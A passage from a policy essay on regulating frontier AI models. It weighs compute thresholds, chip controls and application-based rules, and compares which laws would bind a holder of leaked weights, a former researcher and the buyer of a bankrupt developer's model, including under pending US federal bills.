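A rule about models could still apply when a model changes hands, but someone has to decide which models are dangerous. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is the best first filter because developers know it before training starts, outsiders can check it to some extent, and it roughly tracks what a model can do. They wanted regulators to use it to select models for closer examination, not to decide what safeguards each one needs. Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also had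 a compute threshold, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the critics new evidence. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which attributes the figure to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Those models would not count as frontier models in any of the three states. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough, but the required transparency reports cover only frontier models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover many more models.

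backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since unmonitored ones may soon be enough. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models and not all of them. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then have cut the requirement to a third. If so, somebody could now match Fable 5 with 10^26, right at the states' threshold.

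That guess is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold fall each year. At that rate, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would drop below the states' threshold in about seven months and below the EU's in just under two years. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

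Computing thresholds are also hard to apply after a closure, because a file of weights doesn't record how much computing power went into it. If Tarn's training logs disappeared with its storage account, the buyer might not know whether the model had crossed 10^26. Tests of the model's abilities don't have this problem, since anyone with the file can run them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. In his response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss describes only the raw model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. An investigator could measure loss on an abandoned raw model without any logs, but a leaked chatbot has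 usually had that later training, so its loss would be hard to compare.

Governments can also control computing power itself, instead of using it to classify models. Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI chips are suited to this because governments can detect them, count them, deny people access to them and trace them to a handful of manufacturers. After a leak, controls on chips can still help against anyone who needs a data centre to serve a stolen model to many customers. They do little about the former Tarn researcher, whose experiment runs on a computer already in the house.

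The computer scientist Andrew Ng has long argued that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology, much as they regulate what people build with electric motors rather than the motors themselves. This approach holds up best when a project or company ends, because fraud is illegal whether the model used to commit it came from an active company, a bankrupt one or a private individual. It works well for limited, traceable harms but is a poor defence against a biological attack, since punishment comes after the deaths and may not deter an attacker who expects to die too.

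The law lacks a rule that binds whoever holds the weights of the most dangerous models. US law already has such a rule for dangerous pathogens. A laboratory must register to possess the listed ones and get approval before transferring them, even if somebody else grew the sample. Weights are much easier to copy and hide than a freezer of samples, so a similar rule would not stop a stranger from keeping a copy. But it would bind trustees, buyers, archives and storage companies, which usually want to obey the law and are currently subject to very little law on holding weights.

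### The three cases compared

| Rule | Stranger with leaked weights | Former Tarn researcher | Buyer of Tarn's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | No duty | No duty | No duty unless it trains a frontier model itself |
| EU AI Act | No duty; far below the one-third test | Exempt while the work stays private research | Probably the full duties for systemic risk, if it sells in the EU |
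| Hosts and cloud companies | Can delete the upload and close accounts, but not remove other copies | No host involved | Can cut off the service |
| Export controls | Unclear for leaked weights | May apply to sharing an unpublished method with a foreigner | Commerce can order a shutdown |
| Criminal law | Mainly if the stranger means to help a crime or profit from a stolen secret | Only with intent to harm | The same as for any company |
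| Negligence | Possible, but hard to prove and collect | Possible if carelessness leads to harm | The most practical defendant |
| EU product liability | Exempt while free and non-commercial | No product | Liable as the manufacturer |
| Licences and contracts | Accepted none | The model's licence; confidentiality owed to Tarn's successor | Whatever the sale contract includes |
| Who would notice a breach? | Perhaps the website | Probably nobody | Customers, rivals and regulators |

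Almost no rule applies to the researcher's work, even though it could be the most valuable or the most dangerous of the three. Many rules could apply to the buyer, but the state laws written specifically for frontier models do not.

### What the federal bills would change

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make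 developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

Any of the three would give the government a clearer basis for stopping a hosted model than the letter it sent to Anthropic. The MONITOR Act could also close the largest gap in the buyer's case, if a new owner's relaunch of Tarn's model counted as a release. Evaluators who had already worked inside a failing company could tell a bankruptcy court what its models could do. Nobody in the Character.AI sale had a duty to provide that information.

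Unless the final version required developers to carry insurance, the liability in the SAFE AI draft would help less after a closure, because a bankrupt developer can't pay. It also wouldn't cover a stranger's deliberate removal of safeguards, because it applies only to what is unintended. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a start-up can easily run out of money in that time.

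The proposals mainly concern developers and releases, so they would probably change little for the stranger or the researcher. The buyer's case is much easier to fix. Congress could add a clause that passes a developer's safety duties to anyone who acquires the weights, whatever their revenue, and requires the seller to notify the new regulator before the sale. Tarn's trustee would then have had to tell the regulator that the model was for sale.
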